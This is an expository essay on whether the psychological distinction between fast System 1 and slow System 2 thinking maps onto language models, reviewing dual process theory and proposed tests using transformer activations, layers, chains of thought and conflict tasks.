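# Do language models have a System 1 and a System 2? How the comparison can be tested on their internal states

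## Dual process theory and the parts of a language model

Dual process theories in psychology hold that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the names System 1 and System 2 for these. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and predicts how it continues. People who build and study language models have borrowed the two names but disagree on how to apply them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, classes language models as System 2 because they produce text piece by piece, while other writers call the same models System 1 whenever they answer without writing out any steps.

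Whether the label "System 1" or "System 2" describes anything inside a language model is an empirical question. To ask it properly, we need to know what psychologists mean by the two kinds of thinking and which parts of the model we could search for them.

### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but the answer that comes to mind first is 10 cents. That answer is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. A *lure* is a wrong answer, like this one, that comes to mind first on a problem designed to provoke it.

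Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The lure is 100 minutes, but each machine makes a widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, how long did it take to cover half the lake? The lure is 24 days, and the answer is 47. Frederick meant the test to measure how far people stop to reflect instead of giving the first response that occurs to them. Of the 3,428 people who took it across 35 studies, most of them American students, 33 percent got none right and 17 percent got all three.

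The evidence that people think of the lure first matters more than their scores, because the test would have little to do with two kinds of thinking if the wrong answers were just slips in arithmetic. Frederick points out that the lures dominate the wrong answers. People who got the bat-and-ball problem right had often written 10 cents first and crossed it out, but nobody had crossed out 5 cents and written 10. Those who answered 10 cents estimated that 92 percent of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents estimated 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also do far better on a problem of the same form that invites some calculation, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, and they have to find the price of the bagel.

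The CRT is a cruder measure than this evidence suggests. It counts correct answers, which require some skill with numbers as well as a willingness to reflect. Some people think of the correct answer first, so they have no wrong answer to suppress, and others reflect at length and still get it wrong. Many research participants also already know the items. In surveys, between 44 and 51 percent had seen them before, and those people scored higher.

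Researchers therefore often prefer to compare two versions of one problem. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, gives the example of two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, and the large tray holds 100, 9 of them red. The small tray offers a 10 percent chance of winning and the large one 9 percent, yet many people choose the large tray because it holds more red marbles. This is a *conflict item* because the automatic answer differs from the correct one. In its *no-conflict twin*, both trays hold the same number of white marbles, so counting the red ones leads to the right choice. The arithmetic and wording stay nearly the same, so a difference between the two versions in accuracy, response time or confidence is hard to attribute to them.

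### From Wason and Evans to Kahneman

The idea that there are two kinds of thinking is ancient, but its modern form in the study of reasoning began with a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule and nothing on the back of the 3 could. Only about 10 percent of people choose these two. Typical choices are A alone or A and 3, the cards the rule names. In the 1970s, Wason and Jonathan Evans observed that people who had chosen this way then justified their choice by the logic of the task, so the choice and the justification seemed to come from different processes. According to Social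 Science Space, Evans regards his 1975 paper with Wason as having prepared the way for later work on dual process theory.

A second line of work tested how people's beliefs affect their judgments of logic. In 1983 Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion does not follow, but it is believable, and 71 percent of participants accepted it. When an argument of the same form had an unbelievable conclusion (some millionaires are not rich people), 10 percent accepted it. When the arguments were valid, participants accepted 89 percent of believable conclusions and 56 percent of unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this effect *belief bias*, and language model researchers usually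 call it a *content effect*.

By the 1990s several fields had their own dual-process theories, often developed without knowledge of one another. In 1996 Steven Sloman distinguished associative from rule-based reasoning and argued that a person can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, one from each kind of reasoning. Keith Stanovich brought together about a dozen of these theories in 1999 and gave the two kinds of process the deliberately neutral names System 1 and System 2. He and Richard West used the names again in a widely read 2000 article. In 2002 Kahneman and Frederick used the scheme to explain many known errors in judgement. Their main idea was attribute substitution, in which a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

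In remarks published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Kahneman called System 1 and System 2 "fictitious characters" with no distinctive home in the brain. He apologised for the names but said he kept them because they were useful. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) explain that "System 1" suggests a single system, but the term covers many things, including emotional reactions, habits, overlearned skills and the results of implicit learning, which have little in common except that they run automatically. Stanovich, who coined the names, has therefore given them up, and the two returned to the older terms, Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which distinguish two kinds of process without specifying how many systems carry them out.

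### Defining features and mere correlates

Theorists proposed longer and longer lists of attributes to distinguish the two kinds of thinking. Evans (2008) sorted these attributes into four groups and noted how consistent the lists were from theory to theory. Because of this consistency, readers began to treat every attribute as essential. Evans and Stanovich separated the few features that define the types from the rest, which tend to accompany them under particular conditions.

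| | Type 1 processing | Type 2 processing |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous; does not require working memory | Requires working memory; cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Some typical correlates | Fast, parallel, nonconscious, associative, biased responses, independent of cognitive ability | Slow, serial, conscious, rule-based, correct responses, correlated with cognitive ability |

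A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger is present, without needing higher-level control. For example, an adult who can read cannot look at a familiar word without reading it. Working memory is the store in which a person holds and manipulates a few items for several seconds, as when multiplying 17 by 24 without paper. Its capacity differs reliably between people and correlates strongly with measured intelligence.

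*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates cognitive decoupling with an apple in a tree. Someone who sees the apple can imagine knocking it down with a stone without coming to believe that it has fallen. The imagined apple is a copy, kept apart from the representation of the real one. This separation of supposition from belief lets people set aside an automatic response and reason about alternatives. The essay also infers from the definition that Type 2 processing consists largely of Type 1 steps chained together through working memory, and that this chaining is the difference between the types. For example, to work out 17 × 24, a person may split it into 10 × 24 and 7 × 24, hold 240 in mind, and add 168 to get 408. Several of these steps are automatic for a practised adult.

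Everything in the lower row of the table can come apart from the upper row. A skilled typist does not monitor each keystroke, yet types only when she means to write something, so that her typing is unconscious and intentional at once. Speed is no safer a guide. A person can apply an explicit rule quickly and carelessly or slowly and with care, and Evans and Stanovich treat this as a continuous variation in style, which they call a mode, within Type 2 processing. The critics Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that six such dichotomies ought to fill only 2 of 64 possible combinations if dual process theory were right. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theorist they know of predicted such perfect alignment, and that one property which is both necessary and sufficient is enough to establish a distinction. (Whether even one such property divides human thinking into two kinds is still in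 dispute.)

Error is the correlate that has caused the most confusion. Either type of processing can produce correct answers or mistakes, and Evans and Stanovich say that perhaps the most persistent fallacy about these theories is that Type 1 produces the mistakes and Type 2 the correct answers. Type 1 processing recognises faces, and it serves experts well in settings where they have had long practice with reliable cues. Type 2 processing goes wrong when someone carefully applies a bad rule. Deliberation is strongly associated with correctness in the laboratory because experimenters choose problems that past experience does not solve and that include a tempting wrong answer. So a correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem is not in itself a sign of Type 2 processing, because the person may remember the answer.

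### How the two kinds of processing interact

Dual process theorists also disagree about timing. In *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans distinguishes theories in which Type 1 and Type 2 processing run in parallel from those in which Type 1 supplies a default that Type 2 may revise.

In Sloman's parallel theory, both processes start together and each produces a response. If the responses differ, the reasoner resolves the conflict. On this account, a person given the bat-and-ball problem would be working towards 5 cents from the start, even while 10 cents comes to mind. Evans and Stanovich object that Type 1 processing is usually much faster, so its answer would have to wait for the Type 2 answer. They also think working memory is too limited to use on every problem.

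Their own design, which Kahneman shares, is *default-interventionist*. The automatic answer of 10 cents comes first and stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes. People who are disposed to check their intuitions intervene more often, and people of higher cognitive ability succeed more often when they do. Intervention also depends on how right the first answer feels. Valerie Thompson and her colleagues found that people who are confident of their first answer spend less time rethinking it and are less likely to change it, even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. This part of the theory relies on *metacognitive monitoring and control*, in which a person registers the state of their own thinking (this feels right) and changes the thinking as a result (no need to go on).

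De Neys finds a gap here. If the automatic process can produce only the lure and by definition never the correct answer, an assumption he calls exclusivity, then a conflict between the two answers cannot trigger deliberation, because the correct answer does not exist until deliberation has produced it. He proposes that both answers can begin as intuitions. On the bat-and-ball problem, one intuition is 10 cents and another, perhaps weaker, is 5 cents. Their strengths change over time, and when they are close, the person becomes uncertain. Deliberation starts once the uncertainty passes a threshold and stops when it has fallen again. If one intuition is far stronger than its rivals, the person answers without deliberating, and the answer may well be correct.

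The evidence against exclusivity comes partly from experiments that ask for two responses. Participants answer first under a tight deadline, which should prevent deliberation, and then again with as much time as they like. Many of those who end up correct were correct the first time. De Neys also points to the weak results of experiments that restrict deliberation. For instance, a meta-analysis of cooperation research found that restricting deliberation raised prosocial choices by only 3.1 percent on average.

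These results are strong evidence against the claim that only deliberation can reach the correct answer. They are weaker evidence for the mechanism De Neys proposes instead, because intuition might supply both the correct answer and the lure while choosing the correct one still takes deliberation. Researchers who study the feeling of rightness add that their explanation of when people deliberate never required correct answers to come only from deliberation, because the feeling does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

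The three designs differ in when the lure and the correct answer appear, which is useful to anyone who can observe an answer as it forms. On the strict default-interventionist view, only the lure is present at first, and the correct answer appears later or never. On the parallel view, work on both starts at the beginning. On De Neys's view, both can be present early, at different strengths, and uncertainty between them comes before any deliberation.

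### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically with tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*, from around a dozen in small models to over a hundred in some large ones.

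Each layer has two components. The first, a set of *attention heads*, moves information between token positions. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. The more closely a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the corresponding value. In symbols, the weight of position j for position i is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. On the bat-and-ball problem, a head could bring information about "$1.00 more" to the position where the model has to name a price. The second component, a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

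Neither component overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running vector at the token position:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its output to it, so researchers can inspect it between any two layers to see what information it holds at that point. The numbers the model computes at each layer and token position are its *activations*, also called hidden states. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input.

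A *forward pass* is one run of the input through all the layers. The model then converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the input is the bat-and-ball problem followed by "The ball costs", one forward pass gives some probability to the first token of "10 cents" and some to the first token of "5 cents". The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. In a standard transformer, every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

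A model can use more computation on a question by producing more tokens before it answers. A *chain of thought* is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as input. If the model first writes out 2b + 1.00 = 1.10, each token of the equation takes another forward pass. Later passes can use the earlier tokens and, through attention, the activations at their positions. Developers now train many models to write long chains of thought unprompted, though users once had to ask for them. Reading a chain of thought cannot establish whether it describes the computation that led to the answer.

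Researchers in this field often use three methods to study activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations, for example whether the problem in the input contains a lure. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and compares the sum with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

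*Steering* means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Researchers often compute the vector by subtracting the average activations on one set of inputs from the average on another. They can also vary the vector's strength.

*Ablation* means removing or silencing a part of the model, such as an attention head or one direction in the residual stream, to see which of the model's abilities depend on it. The result depends somewhat on what replaces that part. For example, setting a head's output to zero can disturb the later layers more than replacing it with the head's average output.

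## Five ways of drawing the comparison, and what each predicts

Researchers have applied the distinction between System 1 and System 2 to transformers in different ways. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) follows a common usage, in which a transformer that answers directly is fast System 1 and a model that works through its steps is moving towards System 2. Other writers distinguish between what a model learned in training and what it reads in the prompt, but they disagree about which corresponds to System 1. According to *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), a model that adapts to the wording of its prompt resembles System 1, whereas Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, counts working from the prompt as System 2.

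The statement that language models have both systems can therefore mean at least five things, and each makes its own predictions.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A single forward pass is Type 1 and a chain of thought is Type 2 | Lures dominate the errors when the model answers at once, and writing out steps removes them | Immediate answers resist lures equally well, or the answer does not depend on what the chain contains |
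| Early layers are Type 1 and late layers are Type 2 | On conflict items the lure leads in early layers and the correct answer overtakes it later | The correct answer leads from the start, or the lure overtakes it late |
| Answering from the weights is Type 1 and working from the prompt is Type 2 | Different components carry the stored answer and the answer the prompt calls for | No intervention weakens one without weakening the other |
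| Each type is a mode marked by a direction in activation space | One direction separates the modes on unrelated tasks, and adding it changes how the model reasons | The direction tracks length, topic or difficulty, or fails on new tasks |
| A monitor detects conflict and calls for more computation | A signal rises on conflict items, even ones the model gets wrong, and more computation follows | Silencing the signal leaves the amount of computation unchanged |

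The same answer can be Type 1 under one of these claims and Type 2 under another. Sripada gives an example in the Mindscape podcast interview *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). A model given "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is" continues with "French". This takes only one forward pass, so the answer is Type 1 if Type 2 means writing a chain of thought. But the model also has to infer from the two examples that a nationality should come next, so the answer is Type 2 if Type 2 means working from the prompt.

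### The argument from fixed depth

The best theoretical reason to pair the forward pass with Type 1 and the chain of thought with Type 2 is that a chain of thought allows more steps of computation in sequence. A model with 60 layers performs 60 rounds of computation for each token it produces, whether the question is 20 tokens long or 20,000. If the model writes 500 tokens before it answers, each pass can build on the token the previous pass produced, so the answer can depend on a sequence of up to 500 × 60 = 30,000 rounds.

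*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to explain why it matters whether work can be done in parallel. Extra processors speed up an easy puzzle, where you can fill in many of the blanks independently, but they don't help with a hard one, where each blank depends on others.

Liu and colleagues make the distinction exact with a family of complexity classes called TC. A problem with inputs of size N belongs to TC if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width that grows no faster than a polynomial in N and a depth that grows no faster than a power of log N. If a constant depth is enough, the problem belongs to the smallest class in the family, TC⁰. They call a problem *inherently serial* if it lies outside TC. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that updates in steps, with each cell's next value depending on itself and its two neighbours.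 Eight simple rules govern the updates, but there is no general shortcut to the state of a cell at row N, so finding it requires computing the rows in between.

Earlier theorists had proved that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. A chain of thought lifts this limit because the number of passes can grow with the problem. Liu and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the argument. It assumes that some problems solvable in polynomial time lie outside TC, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns only the worst case. A parallel method may still solve most instances that come up in practice, or approximate the answer well enough.

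The argument has less bearing on dual process theory than it seems to. Serial processing is only a typical correlate of Type 2 processing, which is defined by its need for working memory. The problems psychologists use are also far too small for the theorem to apply. Solving the bat-and-ball problem takes a subtraction and a halving, and nothing about a network with dozens of layers rules out doing both in one pass. Such a network could also solve in one pass a puzzle that Sripada borrows from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell: Julia has two sisters, so how many sisters does her brother Martin have? A model that answers directly will probably say two, but one that first writes out that Julia is also a girl can arrive at three.

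If a model gives the lure on problems like these, the reason must be what it has learned to do in one pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn both shallow heuristics and slower, more general algorithms during training, and fall back on the heuristics when they have too little computation to run the algorithms. This suggestion is close to what dual process theorists say about people, but it does not follow from the fixed-depth theorem.

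### When training absorbs the chain

Training can also move a chain of thought into the forward pass. The original method, by Deng and colleagues, starts with a model that writes out its steps, then removes those steps one at a time during further training until the model gives only the answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a variant of this method works on a problem called parity.

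In their version of parity, the input is a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model must learn from examples which k positions count. If k is 8, multiplying those eight numbers in pairs gives four products, multiplying those in pairs gives two, and one more multiplication gives the answer. A written chain of thought lists all seven results. Huang and colleagues train the model first with the whole chain visible, then with the four lowest products blanked out, then with the next two also blanked out. At each stage one more layer of the network takes over one level of the calculation, until a three-layer model gives the answer in a single pass.

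Without the intermediate products in the training data, no standard gradient-based method can learn this task from a reasonable number of examples. The model therefore needs the chain to learn parity, but not to compute it afterwards. Depth still limits what the model can learn to compute without the chain. Each layer handles one level, so 16 relevant positions would need a fourth layer. The proof covers only a simplified transformer, whose attention depends on tokens' positions and not their content.

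The same thing happens when people practise a skill. A child sounds out a word letter by letter, while an adult recognises it at a glance. Psychologists would say that reading has become automatic, not that the distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 is wrong. Likewise, a model that learns to answer without writing out its chain of thought does not refute the claim that forward passes are Type 1. But it does mean that tasks can't be permanently sorted by type, because whether arithmetic is Type 1 or Type 2 depends on the model and its training. A researcher who compares two models on one task may therefore be comparing a practised skill with an unpractised one.

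Type 1 processing is autonomous, but Huang and colleagues measured only whether the model gave the right answer, so the analogy is incomplete in this respect. To show autonomy, researchers would also have to ask the trained model a different question about the same row of numbers and see whether the parity answer intrudes.

### Layers as a sequence in time

In default-interventionist theory, the lure comes first and any correction comes later. A forward pass also runs in order, so one could treat depth as time and look for Type 1 processing in the early layers and Type 2 in the late ones.

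Treating early layers as System 1 and late layers as System 2 doesn't fit the definitions well. Every layer runs on every input, so the last layer is as automatic as the first. It would be interesting to find that the correct answer overtakes the intuitive wrong answer at layer 30 of 40, but a single process that gathers evidence from layer to layer could equally produce that result.

There is also some evidence against a clean division by depth. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink colour. Reading is more automatic and interferes with the naming. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, gave a version of this task to models that accept images and examined one of them, InternVL 3.5 4B, internally. Groups of features for the word and for the colour appeared in both early and late layers. Features for the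 word, which is the more automatic of the two to process, were therefore not confined to early layers. However, these features represent the word and the colour, and the choice between them could still happen late.

### Sripada and Lewis on knowledge and context

The most developed case that two kinds of processing exist inside a model comes from a paper on cognitive convergence by Sripada and his colleague Richard Lewis, a cognitive scientist. Sripada also explained it on the Mindscape podcast. Training stores an enormous number of associations in a model's weights, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball. Getting from the name to the sport takes little work, and Sripada compares this to fast thinking. He identifies slow thinking with both the chain of thought and in-context processing, in which the model picks up a new pattern or rule from the prompt and applies it while its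 weights stay fixed.

Their experiment creates a conflict between stored associations and a rule. A model would normally continue the prompt "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" with "red". The researchers then add a rule that swaps the names of the colours, which makes "blue" the correct answer. They used Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict the next token, with no further training in following instructions. According to Sripada, they found one set of causal pathways that carries the automatic answer and another that carries the rule's opposing answer. Fine-tuning the model to strengthen the automatic answer had the effects that theories of human conflict tasks predict. Making the rule very long weakened in-context processing and hurt performance only on items where the two answers conflicted.

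The result with the long rule is weaker evidence than it looks. On a no-conflict item, the rule and the habit favour the same word, so applying the rule poorly has little effect on the answer. Any model that weighs a habit against an instruction would show the same pattern, even if a single process did the weighing. The separate pathways are stronger evidence, because a one-process account gives no particular reason to expect them. Sripada described these results without giving effect sizes.

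Some data suggest that models resemble people less closely than Sripada claimed on Mindscape, where he called the correspondence very tight. *CogBattery* (2026) compared many models with people on text versions of standard tasks. On the Stroop task, models showed the same kind of interference as people but much more of it, at least the smaller ones. The models' accuracy fell from 93 percent on no-conflict items to 56 percent on conflict items, while people's fell from 98 to 93 percent. The models were far more likely than people to answer with the word itself, although the gap was smaller for models with 27 billion parameters or more.

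The origin of the structure excites Sripada most. He told Sutton, in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, that he would have expected evolution to have hard-wired it, and he called its appearance in a system trained on next-word prediction "shocking". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such arguments, which is that a feature of human thought may be a general principle of intelligence if it also emerges in a system shaped by different pressures.

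The strength of this inference depends on how different the pressures were. Language models learn from text written by people, which contains both their habits and their worked reasoning. Lewis himself says the convergence is partly unsurprising because many ideas behind neural networks came from cognitive science. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) warns against a related inference, that people think like language models because the models talk like people. Sripada plans to compare people and models more directly by scanning people's brains during conflict tasks and checking whether the patterns correspond to those in the model.

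It is also unclear which stage of training produces the structure. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) studied repetition priming, the effect of earlier exposure to an item on how it is processed later. It reports that a distinction between automatic and controlled processing emerges from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Sripada's model had no such training. Both findings could be right, since the priming study compares whole models, while Sripada's experiment looks for two pathways within a single model.

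Sripada concedes that the two kinds of processing are ends of a continuum, because everything a model does uses both its weights and its activations. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) reach a similar view about learning in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, which shows that a single network can reproduce effects psychologists had attributed to two systems. Still, the contrast between weights and prompt is closer to the psychologists' definitions than the other four claims are. The activations resemble working memory in that a rule from the prompt has to remain available there while the model applies it and, as Sripada notes, structures built there are prone to interference. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) applies a similar contrast to vocabulary, using a Stroop-style test of whether a model can set aside a word's usual meaning when the prompt redefines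 it.

### Modes and monitors

Another possible view is that the whole model switches between two modes, and that a direction in activation space indicates which mode it is in. If v is the direction toward the deliberate mode and h is the residual stream at some position, the dot product v · h measures how deliberate the current processing is, and adding αv to h, with α > 0, should make the processing more deliberate.

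Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, come close to this idea. They argue that the length of a model's output is only a symptom of its "cognitive configuration", which they change by interpolating between models. On five mathematics benchmarks, the blend was more accurate than the model trained to think at length, and still efficient. This suggests that something besides length can be adjusted, but they adjusted the models themselves, and finding a direction in one model's activations would be a further step.

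Finding a direction would not by itself establish two types either. The multiplier α can take any value, so the model could be anywhere between the extremes. The modes that Evans and Stanovich describe vary continuously in this way, within Type 2 processing. To support two types, a researcher would need to find that the model's processing changes in kind somewhere along the scale.

In people, conflict or a weak feeling of rightness prompts further thought, and a model might contain a monitor that does the same job. In Hu's Stroop study, 12 of the 13 models did better on a conflict item when the previous item had also been a conflict item. Psychologists call this conflict adaptation and take it as a sign that people recruit control when they need it. Hu also found a group of features in layers 24 and 25 of InternVL whose activity varied with conflict. Ablating the group increased errors on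 Stroop conflict items and had little effect on other items.

These features evidently help the model deal with conflict, but that doesn't show that they trigger more computation. A standard transformer cannot add layers to a pass that is already under way, so a monitor could increase computation only by influencing later tokens, for instance by making the model start or extend a chain of thought. A test of the monitor would therefore have to trace the signal from the conflict to the length of the chain.

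### One mechanism for short and long chains

Perhaps no monitor or second system is needed. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In their account, a quick intuition is a short completion and deliberation is a long one, and a single network with the same weights produces both. The theory uses language models as a template for human minds and does not rest on measurements of any model's activations.

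On the bat-and-ball problem, the network gives a high probability to "10 cents" and some probability to continuing with the equation "bat = ball + $1". The entropy of this distribution is −Σ p log₂ p over the possible continuations, and it is higher when the probability is spread more evenly. Two equally likely continuations give 1 bit, and a split of 99 to 1 gives about 0.08. Leibo and colleagues suggest that people experience high entropy as conflict and have learned the habit of responding to it by working through the problem step by step.

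The account also explains why a second task interferes with deliberation. Someone rehearsing a string of digits keeps bringing them back into the mental workspace, which interrupts a long chain of thought but barely affects a short completion. It also explains how practice makes reasoning automatic, since sequences a person repeats often enough are stored in the weights.

Leibo and colleagues say that long chains of reasoning can make people more biased, which they take as support for their own account and a problem for dual process theories. In one experiment, people who were good with numbers misread a table about gun control when the correct reading went against their politics, and they used their skill to explain the numbers away. This is a fair objection to the popular version of dual process theory, in which System 2 corrects the mistakes of System 1, but not to the version held by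 Evans and Stanovich, who say that Type 2 processing can go wrong too.

The pattern-completion account keeps much of what Evans and Stanovich mean by Type 2. Long chains depend on a limited workspace and short completions hardly do, which is nearly how they distinguish the two types. Leibo and colleagues deny that a separate system does the deliberating, but the older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" never required one.

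They disagree with Sripada about what is inside the network. If one mechanism produces every completion, damaging the parts that produce quick answers should also impair the individual steps of a long chain of reasoning. If Sripada is right, it should be possible to impair either the quick answers or the steps without impairing the other. An ablation that only stops a model from starting a chain would not distinguish the two views, because a model with a single mechanism could stop deliberating and still be able to carry out each step.

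### Two systems by design

Some models have two modes because their developers built them that way. Many chatbots have a setting that makes the model write a chain of thought before it answers. Dualformer, one of the systems that *MemDuet* (2026) reviews, is a single model trained to have switchable fast and slow modes. MemDuet has a "System 1" that selects passages from a long text in parallel and a "System 2" that decides whether each one should change the system's memory. If a model behaves differently with the switch on, we learn what the developer trained it to do. The psychological names add nothing to that until someone shows that the two modes have the defining features of the two types.

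*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) treats a high reasoning setting as System 2 and tries to justify this by having models count letters in words, which Kahneman regards as a typical System 2 task. If the setting makes a model deliberate, it should improve the counts. But counting letters is hard for people because it demands sustained attention, while models also have difficulty because they receive words as tokens and rarely deal with single letters. Better counting might only mean that the chain of thought spelled the word out.

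A different tradition places System 2 outside the neural network. *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence* (Riedmiller, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, classes neural networks as System 1 and symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, as System 2. Riedmiller's evidence that language models lack System 2 is that they are unreliable on formal problems. For example, a model adds small numbers correctly but then gives 66 for 6 + 58. She analyses what each kind of system can achieve with limited memory, time and data, and concludes that intelligence requires both.

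On this view, searching a model's activations for Type 2 processing must fail. But the view treats all neural networks alike, and the work on serial computation gives a reason to distinguish between them. A transformer that writes a chain of thought can solve problems that it cannot solve in one pass, without any symbolic system attached. Even if intelligence needs two kinds of computation, one network might perform both.

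Engineers can test whether a separate module is worth having. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines a design in which a second network assists the main one. To see whether one network can do both jobs, the paper also trains the main network alone, with the same amount of text and the same number of extra trainable input vectors. The pair has roughly twice as many weights, so if it performs better, the reason may be its size.

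## What a test of the comparison needs

Psychologists still disagree about whether people have two kinds of thinking. A claim that language models have them too can't be more certain than the theory it's based on, so anyone testing it needs to know that theory's weaknesses. Most of them concern what counts as evidence, and they also apply to models.

### Features that fail to cluster

The main criticism of dual process theory is that the features it assigns to each type of processing don't reliably occur together. David Melnikoff and John Bargh repeated this criticism in 2018 in *The Mythical Number Two*. In 2009, Keren and Schul's *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence for them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuition and deliberation both work by applying rules, so one theory can cover both.

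The philosopher Richard Samuels calls a process with features from both the Type 1 and Type 2 lists a case of crossover, and Sorensen's master's thesis, *The Unity of Higher Cognition* (2016), collects examples. Adults judge the size of an Arabic numeral in about 200 milliseconds, even when doing so interferes with their task. Such fast, automatic processing is typical of Type 1, but numerals are a recent invention, and many theorists classify evolutionarily new processes as Type 2. Implicit racial attitudes seem to be unconscious (a Type 1 feature) and yet to follow rules (a Type 2 feature).

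Sorensen also points out that some features go together because of what the words mean. An automatic process will be fast, and controlling a process takes some awareness of it, so finding either pair together doesn't support the theory. Only features that could occur separately can support it. This point applies more strongly to language models than to people, because a chain of thought is slow, serial and compute-intensive by construction. A study that reports all three features of a model's "System 2" has therefore made only one finding.

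Evans and Stanovich answer the clustering complaint by keeping only the defining features, as described earlier, but they concede a point about belief bias. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer had said that belief bias is merely a conflict between two rules, one favouring believable conclusions and the other favouring conclusions that follow from the premises. Evans and Stanovich agree that such a conflict shows only that two things influence the answer, not that two processes produce it. If a language model accepts an invalid argument because the conclusion is believable, that doesn't show that two processes produced its answer either.

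Evans and Stanovich rely on three kinds of evidence for the stronger claim: experiments that hinder one type of processing and leave the other intact, brain imaging, and correlations with cognitive ability. Their main experimental example is again belief bias. When people judge arguments under time pressure, or while holding something else in memory, their logical accuracy falls and their belief bias rises. Evans and Stanovich argue that if these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and the influence of both logic and belief could have weakened.

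Under the narrow definition, even holding a phone number in mind has one of the marks of Type 2 processing, because it requires working memory, although nobody would call it reasoning. Type 1 covers whatever is left over, so there is no single thing to look for when searching for a model's Type 1 component. Type 2 is a better target because it depends by definition on a resource that an experimenter can use up.

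The most recent large exchange, De Neys's 2023 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* and its 34 commentaries, did not settle the matter. The commentaries ranged from a defence of the distinction between long-term knowledge and short-term control to a charge that dual process theory has fatal flaws. De Neys takes no position on the number of processes. He says single- and dual-process theorists agree that people sometimes intuit and sometimes deliberate, but disagree about whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. His criticisms apply to both camps. So evidence that a lure and a correct answer compete inside a model from an early layer would fit his account of timing but leave the number of processes open.

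### Tests that are valid for people

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. People's crossed-out answers and misplaced confidence are some evidence that the Cognitive Reflection Test has construct validity for people, but this evidence doesn't automatically apply to language models.

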